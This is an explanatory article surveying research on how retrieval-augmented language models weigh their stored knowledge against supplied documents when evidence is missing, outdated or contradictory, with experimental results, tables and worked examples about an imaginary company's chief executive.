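# Whether retrieval-augmented language models fall back on stored knowledge when the needed information is new

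## Stored knowledge, supplied evidence and the meanings of "novel"

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It can answer a factual question using its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that are set during training and determine its output, or using text supplied in its input along with the question. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches documents for a question and adds them to the model's input. Developers adopted RAG largely because training ends on a fixed date, so the weights contain neither yesterday's news nor a client's private files.

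A language model still has the knowledge it stored in training when it is given documents. If the documents do not answer the question, the model may fall back on that knowledge, either to answer or to choose the next step of a longer task. Whether this fallback helps or harms depends on what the model has stored, which in turn depends on what exactly is new about the question.

### How a model comes to store facts

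In one form of training, a program hides part of a passage, the model predicts the missing words, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right words more probable. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) illustrates this with a sentence about Franklin D. Roosevelt's birth in January 1882, with some words removed. Linking the name, the event and the date helps the model fill such gaps, and after enough passages of this kind the link remains in the weights. The model can then answer a question about when Roosevelt was born without being given a document. Most current models learn by predicting the next word instead of filling gaps, but facts enter the weights in much the same way. Training doesn't guarantee that a model will retain a particular fact, and the weights have no entry for Roosevelt that an editor could look up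 and correct.

Facts that a model retains in this way are its stored knowledge, which research papers call parametric knowledge because "parameters" is another word for weights. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, write each fact as a triple of subject, relation and answer, such as (Paris, is the capital of, France). For an imaginary company, the triple might be (Dunmore Tools, has as chief executive, Marta Quist).

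A model learns a fact from text, and further training on other subjects may then weaken it. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for following facts through training, describes models that keep learning some facts and forgetting others until training ends. Later text may also give a new answer for the same subject and relation. Davidson and colleagues point out that such updates usually add information without cancelling any. For example, an article announcing that Paul Denham now runs Dunmore Tools seldom adds that every older article naming Quist is out of date. Training on the new article can therefore strengthen the new answer while traces of the old one remain. Once training stops, the stored answer stays the same even if the company's leadership changes.

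### From a query to an answer

Suppose a supplier's employee asks a RAG system who the chief executive of Dunmore Tools is. The system's operator has already split documents into short passages and built a searchable index of them. A program called a retriever compares the question with the index, by shared words or by numerical representations of meaning, and picks the few passages that match best. The system combines instructions, passages and question into one text, called the prompt. The model takes the prompt as input and generates an answer, often citing one of the passages. The passages are the supplied evidence, a term that also covers text a user pastes in or a search tool returns.

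Asai, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval*, use two formulas to describe language models with and without retrieval. A model without retrieval computes *y* = *f*θ(*x*), where *x* is the input, *y* the output and θ the weights. A model with retrieval computes *y* = *f*θ(*x*, *z*), where *z* is the retrieved text. The weights θ appear in both formulas, and they contain both the model's stored facts and the command of language it needs to read *z*. The second formula does not specify how much of the answer comes from *z*.

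Retrieval also does not ensure that *z* is useful. A typical retriever returns the best matches in the collection even when they are poor. For the Dunmore question, it may return a product catalogue and the address of the head office. Text like this, which cannot support a definite answer to the question, is insufficient evidence.

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, named the method and described the advantage of keeping part of a system's knowledge outside the weights, where an operator can replace it. To test this, they built one index from Wikipedia as of December 2016 and another as of December 2018, listed 82 world leadership positions that had changed hands in between, and asked the same model questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" with each index. If the model takes its answers from the documents, the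 answers should change with the index.

In basic RAG, the designer fixes the sequence of steps, and the system often searches only once. A search agent is a language model that controls the sequence. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the loop in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*: the model decides whether to search, writes the query, examines the results, and then either searches again or stops and answers. Search agents suit multi-step (or "multi-hop") questions, whose answers need several linked facts. For example, to find out where the chief executive of Dunmore Tools went to university, an agent must first identify the chief executive and then look up that person's education.

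The loop gives stored knowledge more chances to affect the search. An agent with Quist's name in its weights might skip the first lookup and immediately search for her university. If Quist has left, every page it then opens will be about the wrong person, even though the pages may all be accurate.

### Three things that can be new

Researchers use "novel" for at least three situations, and each leaves the model with something different to fall back on.

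A new entity is a person, place or thing that the model has stored nothing about. Dunmore Tools, for example, may have opened after training ended, or may be too small to have been mentioned in the training text. In either case, the model has no stored answer that could conflict with the supplied evidence or support it.

A changed fact concerns a familiar entity whose details are no longer the same. The model has stored Quist, but Denham has since taken over. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, separates static facts, which have one permanent answer, from temporal facts, which change over time, and disputable facts, whose answer depends on the viewpoint. A company's founder is a static fact, while its chief executive is a temporal one. For a temporal fact, the model may have stored an answer that was correct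 in its training text.

An unfamiliar rule is a pattern in a task or environment that differs from what training would lead the model to expect. Suppose the statutes of Dunmore Tools put an officer called the secretary in charge of the firm and make the presidency ceremonial. A model that finds "Marta Quist, president" on the company's website may answer that Quist runs the firm. It has taken the name correctly from the page but relied on a general assumption about what presidents do, which is wrong here. Another page about Quist would not correct this mistake, but the statutes or a record of who actually gives the orders would.

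All of these differ from a case in which the fact is familiar and only its document is missing. In that case, Quist still runs the company, the model has stored her name, and the retriever has failed to find the page that confirms it. Because the fact isn't new, fallback gives the right answer. Experimenters create this situation when they remove the documents about a famous subject, so a high score on such a test does not show that fallback would be safe for a new entity or a changed fact.

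### Six cases and four outcomes

The stored answer may be right, outdated or absent, and the supplied evidence may or may not settle the question, which gives six cases. Strictly, fallback can occur only when the evidence does not settle the question. For the cases where it does, the last column gives the answer the model would produce if it used its weights despite the evidence.

| Stored answer | Supplied evidence | What a reliable system would do | What reliance on stored knowledge would produce |
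|---|---|---|---|
| Right: Quist, who still heads the company | Settles it: a current page names Quist | Answer "Quist" and cite the page | "Quist", correct |
| Right: Quist, who still heads the company | Does not settle it: a catalogue and an address | Search again; failing that, offer Quist as the last known head, unconfirmed, or abstain if the instructions allow only the documents | "Quist", correct |
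| Outdated: Quist, whom Denham has replaced | Settles it: a current page names Denham | Answer "Denham" and cite the page | "Quist", wrong, against the page |
| Outdated: Quist, whom Denham has replaced | Does not settle it: a catalogue and an address | Search again; failing that, offer Quist as the last known head, unconfirmed, or abstain if the instructions allow only the documents | "Quist", wrong, with nothing in the evidence to expose the error |
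| Absent: the model has stored nothing about the company | Settles it: a current page names Denham | Answer "Denham" and cite the page | A guess, against the page |
| Absent: the model has stored nothing about the company | Does not settle it: a catalogue and an address | Search again; failing that, abstain | A guess, most likely wrong |

When only the catalogue and the address come back, the advice is the same whether Quist still runs Dunmore Tools or has left, because the model's weights and prompt are identical in both cases. No rule for using memory can therefore give the unqualified answer "Quist" when it is true and withhold it when it is false. The system can do better only with a further clue, such as today's date, the general knowledge that companies change their heads every few years, or a line in the catalogue thanking "our former chief executive".

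When the evidence is missing, there are four possible results. These include correct recall, where the stored answer is still true, and an outdated answer, where the stored answer used to be true. In a test by Roberts and colleagues, their model was asked who the secretary of state for Northern Ireland was and named James Brokenshire, but the answer key listed his successor, Karen Bradley. They classed the question as unanswerable without knowing the date it refers to, which shows that answer keys can also become outdated.

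A guess is an answer with no stored fact behind it, though it need not be random and can be right. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of the statement that the author Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden. A model may complete it correctly because it has stored her birthplace, because people with Swedish-sounding names tend to come from Sweden, or because it picked a country on little evidence. The paper separates the name-based inference from pure guesswork, but neither requires the model to have stored anything about Lindgren.

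Abstention means declining to answer, or replying that the evidence is insufficient. It is the right response when a company is absent from the model's weights and the search returns nothing useful. But abstention does not prove that the model lacks the fact. In an example from *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a model without documents correctly answered that the American football player Colin Kaepernick played for the San Francisco 49ers. The model replied "Not enough information" when it was given retrieved passages that did not answer the question and told to use only those passages. Whether such a reply counts as a failure depends on whether the user wanted the fact or only what the documents could support.

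### Why a correct answer does not reveal its source

If the name "Quist" is both on a current page and in the model's weights, the answer "Quist" could have come from either, even if the model cites the page. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of two models asked for the capital of Germany. One takes "Berlin" from a document and cites it. The other produces "Berlin" from its weights, then finds a document that agrees and cites that. The two outputs are identical. They define a citation as faithful only if the document supports the statement and also had a causal influence on it. Checking the answer against the document tests only the first condition.

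To find out what caused an answer, an experimenter has to change something and see whether the answer changes. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replace a value throughout the retrieved passages with a false one and ask the question again. If the model now gives the false value, it has used the passages, and if it repeats the original, it has used its weights. If the answer contains both values or neither, the case is undecided.

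A simpler check is to ask the model a question without documents or tools, which Roberts and colleagues called "closed-book question answering", and then ask it again with the evidence supplied. If the model fails the first time and succeeds the second, the gain probably came from the evidence. If it succeeds both times, the second answer could have come from either stored knowledge or the evidence. Tang and colleagues therefore credit retrieval with a correct answer only if the model could not have answered correctly without the evidence and the evidence changed its answer. Experimenters have to test each model separately because models differ in what they have stored. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), for instance, every model first answers every question without evidence, and a judge marks each reply as correct, wrong or abstaining.

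Closed-book scores can overstate or understate what a model has stored. A correct answer may be a guess, especially when the question names the candidates. For example, guessing whether Quist or Denham runs Dunmore Tools will be right half the time. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) discounts correct closed-book answers for this reason where the question names the options. A prompt that demands a best guess also measures something different from one that forbids guessing. Many RAG systems tell the model to answer only from the documents, an instruction that can't be used when there are none, so closed-book instructions have to differ, as *In RAG We Trust?* acknowledges. Some of the difference between scores with and without documents may therefore come from the instructions.

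A model may answer wrongly even though it has stored the fact, because the question failed to elicit it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, give the example of a model that can say where the band Oasis played its first gig, the Boardwalk club, but cannot say which famous band first played at the Boardwalk. They therefore distinguish facts that are encoded, meaning stored, from facts that are known. They put each question to the model several times and compute the share of right answers among those they can grade as right or wrong. A fact counts as encoded if this share exceeds one half on at least one task that recreates the text around the fact in its source. It counts as known only if the share exceeds one half on every question in a set that varies the phrasing and direction. One wrong answer to a closed-book question therefore cannot show whether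 a fact is encoded but not known, or not stored at all. Tests with insufficient evidence are also harder to interpret, because a passage that lacks the answer may still contain a cue that helps the model recall it.

Researchers with access to a model's training text can check more directly whether it contained an answer. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) uses small models whose entire training collection is public. For each test question, the researchers search that collection for documents that contain the answer string, then have another language model confirm that the surrounding text answers the question. They can then sort the questions by whether the training collection contained the answer. Developers of the leading commercial models do not publish their training collections, so experimenters who need to be sure that such a model has not stored the answer usually have to ask about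 something invented or something that did not exist when training ended.

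## Experiments in which the document contradicts the model

The altered-passage test that Abbas and colleagues used is a version of an older type of experiment on knowledge conflict, which is disagreement between a model's stored answer and a supplied document. The experimenter establishes the model's answer, supplies a document that gives a different one, and counts how often the model switches. If a model has stored Marta Quist as head of Dunmore Tools, a page naming Paul Denham as head creates a conflict, whether Denham really has the job or the experimenter made the page up.

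*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) includes the question "Who did US fight in world war 1?", with a passage that gives the date on which the United States declared war on Germany. A program replaces every "Germany" in the passage with another place name from the same set of questions, so it reads "The United States declared war on Taiwan on April 6, 1917". The model received the question and the altered passage and answered "Germany", which counts as the original answer. "Taiwan" would have counted as the substitute, and anything else as "other".

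Longpre and colleagues report a memorization ratio, *M* = *p*o / (*p*o + *p*s), where *p*o is the share of original answers and *p*s is the share of substitutes. If 20 answers in 100 are original, 50 are substitutes and 30 are neither, the ratio is 20/70, or about 29%. Because the ratio leaves out answers that are neither, it can be well above the share of original answers. Some later studies report the ratio and others report the share, so their percentages are not always comparable.

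### Early results and why they differ

Longpre and colleagues further trained T5, a family of Google models, on either Natural Questions, a set of queries people typed into a search engine, or NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles. They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly with the unaltered passage. Given the altered passage, the model trained on Natural Questions repeated the original answer up to 20% of the time, and the one trained on NewsQA up to 75%.

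Memorization was much more common on questions the model had seen in training. The model trained on Natural Questions had a memorization ratio of 29.5% on its training questions but only 1.5% on new questions whose answers did not occur in that training set. On training questions, the ratio also rose with model size, from under 15% for the smallest model to at least 50% for the largest. Many answers matched neither the original answer nor the substitute. In a sample of 40 of these, almost half did not appear in the passage. For example, when a passage had been altered to define "El Pollo Loco" as "Chile", a model translated the phrase as "the oiled bird".

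Swapping a name can leave a passage that makes little sense. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, give the example of a text in which London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C." The researchers therefore asked ChatGPT to write a complete new passage supporting each wrong or rival answer. One such passage describes Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France and cites a royal palace and a government website as evidence. The researchers dropped questions on which a model's own answer was unstable, and had the model choose between its own answer, the passage's answer and "uncertain".

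The result was nearly the reverse when the passages were fluent. Given two such passages and no opposing ones, ChatGPT had a memorization ratio of 3.7% on PopQA, a set of questions generated from the Wikidata database. This means it chose the passages' answer in about 96% of the cases where it gave either that answer or its stored one. Across all eight models, the ratio ranged from 1.7% to 15.8%. On yes-or-no questions that need several facts, it reached 44.9% for one small model.

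Xie and colleagues also gave models one passage for each answer and concluded that models favour evidence that agrees with their memory. A model with no preference would have a ratio of 50%, so the figures support this conclusion better for GPT-4, at 65%, than for ChatGPT, at 43%. GPT-4 still chose its own answer half the time when two passages contradicted it and only one agreed.

These experiments mostly tested whether a model would change its answer. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) also examined whether the model was right to change it. They wrote 1,294 questions on drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, and changed the answers in the accompanying documents by varying amounts. When the document was wrong and the model's own answer was right, GPT-4o switched to the document's answer 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. When the document was right and the model's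 own answer was wrong, the six models tested kept their own answer in only 4% to 7% of cases.

Models were less likely to follow an altered document when the change was larger. Without a document, GPT-4o said Frank Thompson Jr. became chairman of a US House committee in 1975 (the right year is 1976). It answered 1965 when an altered document gave that year, but answered 1975 again when the document gave 1899 or 2053. Models were also less likely to switch when they had assigned a high probability to their first answer. On the type of question where this effect was largest, a rise of ten percentage points in that probability was associated with a 4.5-point drop in how often models followed the document.

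When a document contradicts the model in ordinary retrieval, the document is usually right and the model is out of date or mistaken. Experiments with invented documents don't reproduce this situation well. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, therefore kept only questions that a model answered wrongly without a document, and then supplied a real passage containing the right answer. For instance, a model that answered that Nikola Tesla had caught malaria in 1873 was given a biographical passage in which the illness was cholera. Across six question sets, the three main models kept their wrong answers in 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. Some of the new answers were also wrong. Llama2-7B, a small open model, switched to the correct answer in 77% of cases on average and to a different wrong answer in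 21%.

In many of the remaining failures, the model's wrong answer also appeared in the passage. Asked who the main performer was at a Super Bowl halftime show, one model had answered "Beyoncé". It kept that answer when given a passage that named Coldplay as the headline act and Beyoncé as a guest. Depending on the question set, between 32% and 88% of the wrong answers that Llama2-7B kept appeared in the passage, compared with 5% to 28% of its answers across all conflicts. To test whether the answer's presence in the text was responsible, Kortukov and colleagues added the model's wrong answer after the passage under the label "Unrelated text". On Natural Questions, this raised the share of wrong answers that Llama2-7B kept from 1.4% to 12.5%.

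Kortukov and colleagues compare their low failure rates with the 20% and 75% reported in 2021 and attribute the difference to their realistic documents. That is probably part of the explanation, but the 2021 study used questions the models had answered correctly, while Kortukov and colleagues used questions they had answered incorrectly. A wrong answer is more likely to be a guess or a weakly stored fact. The *ClashEval* results suggest that this matters. Its models kept 21% to 58% of their correct answers when given an altered document, compared with 4% to 7% of their wrong answers when given a true one. This comparison is also imperfect, because some of the altered values were absurd and the models had good reason to ignore them.

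### The same questions under several conditions

The early studies are hard to reconcile because they used different models, questions and documents. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, held these fixed and varied the situation. The experiment tested five models on 450 PopQA questions, divided equally into obscure, middling and famous by views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Each model first answered without a document. It then saw one sentence with a false answer, such as a statement that David Nutter directed a film made by Gus Trikonis, followed by the question.

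In a second version, the conversation included the model's first answer as its own earlier turn. The user then said that a new source disagreed, gave the false sentence and repeated the question. In a third version, run on 100 of the questions, the model was told to answer from its own knowledge. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model adopted the false answer.

| Model | Sentence alone, obscure facts | Sentence alone, famous facts | After its own answer, obscure facts | After its own answer, famous facts | Told to use its own knowledge, all facts |
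|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |

When the false sentence stood alone, four of the five models adopted it almost every time, even when it was about a famous subject. Llama adopted it less often. Some of the sentences it refused could not be true, including one that named an Assyrian king as the father of the American senator Rand Paul.

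Most models switched less often once they had given their own answer, especially on famous facts. The model's first answer was by then part of its input, so both answers were in the text, as Coldplay and Beyoncé both were in the halftime passage. The prompt also warned of a disagreement, so the drop in switching may not reflect stored knowledge alone. In a shorter version, where the user only reminded the model of what it had said, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time, compared with 84.0% in the two-turn version. DeepSeek's low figures are harder to interpret, because about a quarter of its answers after it had given its own matched neither candidate.

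### Popularity and phrasing

Well-known facts appear more often in training text, so a model may store them more firmly. The two-turn results fit this idea. In Jeripity Venkata's regression, each unit increase in the logarithm of a subject's page views lowered the odds of adopting the false answer by 31% to 40%, depending on the model. Gemini's effect was weak and disappeared in some versions of the analysis. Xie and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern when they showed models a passage supporting each answer. GPT-4's memorization ratio reached about 80% on the most popular questions.

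A model might also give up an obscure answer easily because it had never stored one. The five models in the *Three Regimes* experiment answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without a document, so many of the answers they later abandoned were wrong, and some were presumably guesses. When Llama 4 Maverick was reminded of its first answer, it adopted the false sentence on 83% of the questions it had got wrong and 57% of those it had got right. The main regressions don't control for whether the first answer was correct, so they cannot separate the effect of how firmly a fact is stored from the effect of whether it is stored at all.

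In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 models with downloadable weights, using prompts such as one that gives London as the capital of Poland and then asks for Poland's capital. They also measured what each model could recall when nothing contradicted it. Larger models generally kept the stored answer more often. Some small models never gave a book's real author when the prompt contradicted it, but they could not name the author without the contradiction either, so this result does not show that they favored the prompt over stored knowledge.

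The popularity effect was less general than earlier work had suggested. Seventeen of the 31 models gave more stored answers about countries that are mentioned more often, but Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, showed no such relation. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on far more text may store even rare facts well, or that the word frequencies used to measure popularity may not match those in the models' undisclosed training data.

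Wording had a larger effect. When a plain question-and-answer prompt contained the false capital, Qwen3-14B gave the stored capital 0% of the time. That figure rose to 95% when an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" replaced the question. Inserting an unrelated paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question also changed the results by tens of percentage points, upward in some models and downward in others. The prompts were raw text for the model to continue, without the formatting that chat products add, so the exact figures may not apply to those products. Still, results from a single template are weak evidence of whether a model generally follows documents or its stored knowledge.

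### Telling the model which source to use

In the *Three Regimes* experiment, specifying in the prompt which source the model should use had the largest effect. When instructed to use only the document, all five models adopted the false answer on essentially every question. When instructed to use their own knowledge, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini adopted it 6% to 12% of the time, as the last column of the table shows, while Llama and DeepSeek still did so 51% and 71% of the time. The second prompt also included a warning that the document might contain errors, which may account for some of the change. *ClashEval* similarly found that GPT-4 followed documents less when prompted to use reasonable judgment than when prompted to adhere to them strictly.

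Such instructions work less well with richer passages. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) used questions for which published sources support more than one answer, keeping only those on which a model consistently preferred one answer and rejected the other. It then gave the model a passage that agreed with its answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it implausibly. For the question of how the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos formed, a plausible rival explanation is the pull of Mars's gravity, and an implausible one is a dance party.

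When GPT-5.2 was told to rely only on its own knowledge, it chose its own answer 89.2% of the time if the passage agreed with that answer, 33.7% if the passage contradicted it plausibly, and 71.8% if the passage contradicted it implausibly. Wording the instruction more strongly changed the overall scores but not this ordering. When Sun and colleagues instead told GPT-5.2 to use only the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with an implausible passage than with an agreeing one. Conflict made little difference when the task was only to copy the relevant sentence.

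Several differences could explain the gap between GPT-5.5's 6% and GPT-5.2's poor score when shown a plausible contradiction. Besides the models, the materials differed, and a bare sentence about a film's director is easier to dismiss than a sourced paragraph defending a reasonable alternative. Sun and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 write an explanation before choosing among four options, which may have increased the passage's influence on its answer. Their test is closer to the problem RAG designers face, since retrieved pages usually contain more than one sentence and are seldom absurd.

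### When the model is the grader

Researchers often use a language model to grade other models' answers. The grader receives the question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decides whether the two answers match. Here too, the model should follow the supplied text over its stored knowledge.

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models grading answers follow a reference answer that contradicts their stored knowledge. The reference answers were replaced with different ones. If the new reference is the racing driver Lando Norris and the candidate also answers "Lando Norris", the grader should mark the answer correct, even if its stored knowledge differs. Thirteen models graded answers from four question sets. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's verdicts were 98.5% accurate with the original references and 49.8% accurate with randomly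 swapped ones, which is no better than chance. The errors were most severe when the grader rejected answers that matched the new reference.

In a further test, Lee and colleagues took the cases where a grader's own answer differed from the original reference and made that answer the new reference. The loss of accuracy almost vanished. This helps to rule out mere confusion, since the graders could evidently compare two answers but failed when the reference contradicted what they had stored. More detailed instructions, worked examples and requests for step-by-step reasoning did not solve the problem, but the choice of grader made a large difference. GPT-5 lost less than three percentage points on each of the four sets. Qwen-3-30B lost 49 points on SciQ, while the version that reasons before answering lost 14.

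Sun and colleagues found the same fault in their own work. A passage recommended treating toothache with sandpaper and motor oil, and a model's answer repeated this advice, as the task required. GPT-4o, the grader, marked the answer incorrect because the advice was dangerous. In a check of 50 examples, agreement between GPT-4o and human graders was 0.79 on a scale that corrects for chance, compared with 0.90 between the humans. Sun and colleagues therefore switched to multiple-choice questions.

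If the grader is a model that relies on its stored knowledge over the answer key, an experiment on knowledge conflict could undercount the answers that follow the document. The problem also affects tests of recent facts. A grader that has stored Quist as head of Dunmore Tools might mark "Denham" wrong even though that is the answer in the updated key.

### Changed facts, and the cases the design leaves out

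The trials in which the document was right and the model was wrong are encouraging for facts that have changed. In both *ClashEval* and the study with real documents, models kept the wrong answer in well under a tenth of these cases. If a current page plainly states that Denham runs Dunmore Tools, a model that has stored Quist as the person in charge will probably answer "Denham".

Pages about a change often give the old answer as well as the new one, the condition under which Kortukov and colleagues found most of their failures. An article announcing that Denham has succeeded Quist, for example, contains both names. A surprising change may also look like an error. Models tended to reject values far from what they had stored, which helps when the document is wrong but does harm when the fact has changed greatly. Training text may also have repeated an outdated answer thousands of times while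 it was still true, so models could hold on to it more firmly than the low failure rates for wrong answers suggest. Experiments that use false statements about lasting facts, such as who directed a film, cannot show whether they do.

These experiments cannot test new entities, because the model needs a stored answer for the document to contradict. Xie and colleagues discarded every question to which a model replied "unknown". If experimenters keep such questions and require an answer, the model may guess, and dropping a guess does not show how it chooses between stored knowledge and evidence. The news questions in *ClashEval* come closest to testing new information. GPT-4o answered 8.8% of them correctly without a document and 97.1% with a document containing the right answer.

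In nearly all of these trials, the document gave a definite answer, true or false, so the model did not have to decide what to do without one, and fallback in the strict sense could not occur. How a model responds to contradiction is also a poor guide to what it does when the document contains no answer. In a side experiment, Xie and colleagues asked models questions for which they had firm stored answers and gave them a single irrelevant passage. ChatGPT gave its stored answer only 9.8% of the time and chose "uncertain" in 72% of cases. Llama2-7B, which had followed contradicting passages about as readily as ChatGPT, almost never chose "uncertain" and took an answer from the irrelevant passage 92.4% of the time.

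## Experiments in which the evidence is missing

Xie and colleagues briefly tested what models do when the evidence is missing in their side experiment with irrelevant passages. Other researchers have studied this at length. They ask a model a question, supply text that does not answer it, and count correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Researchers who test search agents create the same situation by removing pages from the agent's index.

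A wrong answer in such a test may be an outdated fact, a guess, or something the model copied from an irrelevant passage. *Toward Robust RALMs* (Park and Lee, 2024) gives an example of copying. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, a model answered Yuval Katzenelson, an Israeli teenager whom one passage called a "first prize winner" in 2012, instead of Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen. This error is the opposite of fallback, because the model relied on the supplied text when it should have ignored it.

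### When evidence counts as insufficient

The experimenter must first establish that the text does not answer the question. Park and Lee treated a question as unanswerable if none of the five retrieved passages contained the words of the answer. This check fails when a passage gives the answer in other words or mentions the right name in an unrelated context.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a more careful definition. A supplied text gives sufficient context for a question if and only if some answer to the question would be plausible given what the text states. Suppose the question is which country Ali lives in. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is a Paris in France and another in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, it becomes sufficient, since no train runs from Texas to France.

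The definition of sufficient context does not require the answer to be true. A page that wrongly names Marta Quist as head of Dunmore Tools is sufficient for the question of who heads the company. A program can therefore apply the definition without an answer key. Joren and colleagues used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for this, and its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 test cases. They then used it to sort questions by whether the context was sufficient. The questions came from FreshQA, which covers time-sensitive facts, and from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which include many multi-step questions. On MuSiQue, 55.4% of the questions had insufficient context, even though the passages come with the question set. Joren and colleagues also used a sufficiency rating to help a system decide when to abstain.

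Another shortcut is to count the evidence as insufficient when a retriever returns none of the documents that annotators have listed as relevant. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, checked this on questions from conversations, using four retrievers of different quality. The share of texts labelled insufficient that still contained the answer ranged from 28% to 72%, and it was larger for better retrievers. An experimenter who uses such labels can therefore conclude that a model recalled an answer when it read the answer in the retrieved text.

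### Models that answered when they could have abstained

People had labelled 52 of the 115 test cases as insufficient. The table shows how many of these each of five models from 2024 answered correctly, abstained on or answered wrongly. The counts are calculated from the percentages that Joren and colleagues report.

| Model | Correct answers | Abstentions | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 | 32 | 8 |
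| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4 | 38 | 10 |
| Gemma 27B | 5 | 29 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 28 | 19 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 26 | 21 |

Every model abstained at least half the time, but when they answered, most gave far more wrong answers than correct ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave four wrong answers for each correct one. GPT-4o was an exception, with more correct answers than wrong ones.

Supplying documents also made models abstain less overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is desirable, because many of the documents contained the answer. Joren and colleagues suggest that the rest may occur because any supplied text, useful or not, raises a model's confidence.

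Nobody appears to have repeated this test on the leading models of 2026, so the rates describe models now two years old. Smaller models of the same period did worse. Park and Lee told models to reply "unanswerable" if the passages did not contain the answer. GPT-4o-mini replied "unanswerable" to 44% of the unanswerable questions from Natural Questions and gave a wrong answer to 54%. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 gave a wrong answer to 96%. A version of Gemma abstained on 52% of these questions, but it also replied "unanswerable" to 29% of the questions that its passages did answer, so part of its abstention rate reflects a general tendency to abstain.

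*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) makes the missing evidence harder to notice. A language model rewrote passages from ten question sets so that they stayed on the subject but no longer supported the answer. One question asks whether more Dallas commuters carpooled or took public transit in 2009. The rewritten passage gives figures only for 2015, when 12.8% carpooled and 3.5% took transit. The prompt told models to use only the passage and to answer "unknown" if it lacked the information.

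Across 18 models, accuracy was between 13.6 and 68.4 percentage points lower than with the original passages. Phi-3-medium, a Microsoft model, fell the most, from 75.8% to 7.4%. These scores measure failure to abstain, which can happen without fallback on stored knowledge. A model that answers "carpooling", for example, has probably extended the 2015 figures to 2009, which requires no stored fact about Dallas.

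### Correct answers that closed-book tests did not predict

When the context was insufficient, the strongest models that Joren and colleagues tested answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly on the three larger question sets, compared with 8% to 23% on the 52 hand-labelled cases. The smaller set was deliberately difficult, whereas GPT-4o correctly answered 48% of the questions in HotpotQA, one of the larger sets, without any documents.

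Joren and colleagues believe that stored knowledge accounts for most of the correct answers models give when the context is insufficient. But when they removed the questions that a model had answered correctly in a closed-book test, many of these correct answers remained. Some were probably lucky guesses, since a guess has an even chance of being right on a yes-or-no question or on a choice between two options, such as whether the band Chvrches or Goodbye Mr. Mackenzie has more members. In other cases, the program that rated the context or the one that graded the answer had made a mistake.

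In some of the remaining cases, the model took part of the answer from the text and part from its weights. One question is which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The supplied text lists the film's actresses but not their television roles. A model that has stored the roles but not the film's cast fails the closed-book test, then answers correctly when the text names the actress. This is fallback in the strict sense, because the final step relies on stored knowledge, but a closed-book test of the whole question cannot detect it.

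The filter also misses facts that a model has stored but does not output. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every FreshQA question when it had no documents, perhaps because the answers depend on the date. A filter that removes questions the model answers correctly without documents would remove none of these. But when given insufficient documents, the model answered 41% of the questions correctly.

Kochergin and Konovalov found a similar increase. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered 1% of questions correctly with no documents and 23% to 30% with retrieved text that judges had rated insufficient. The questions it could already answer without documents account for almost none of that difference. The text may have contained partial clues or triggered recall of stored knowledge, and the judges may have missed some answers in the text.

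### Irrelevant text that suppresses known facts

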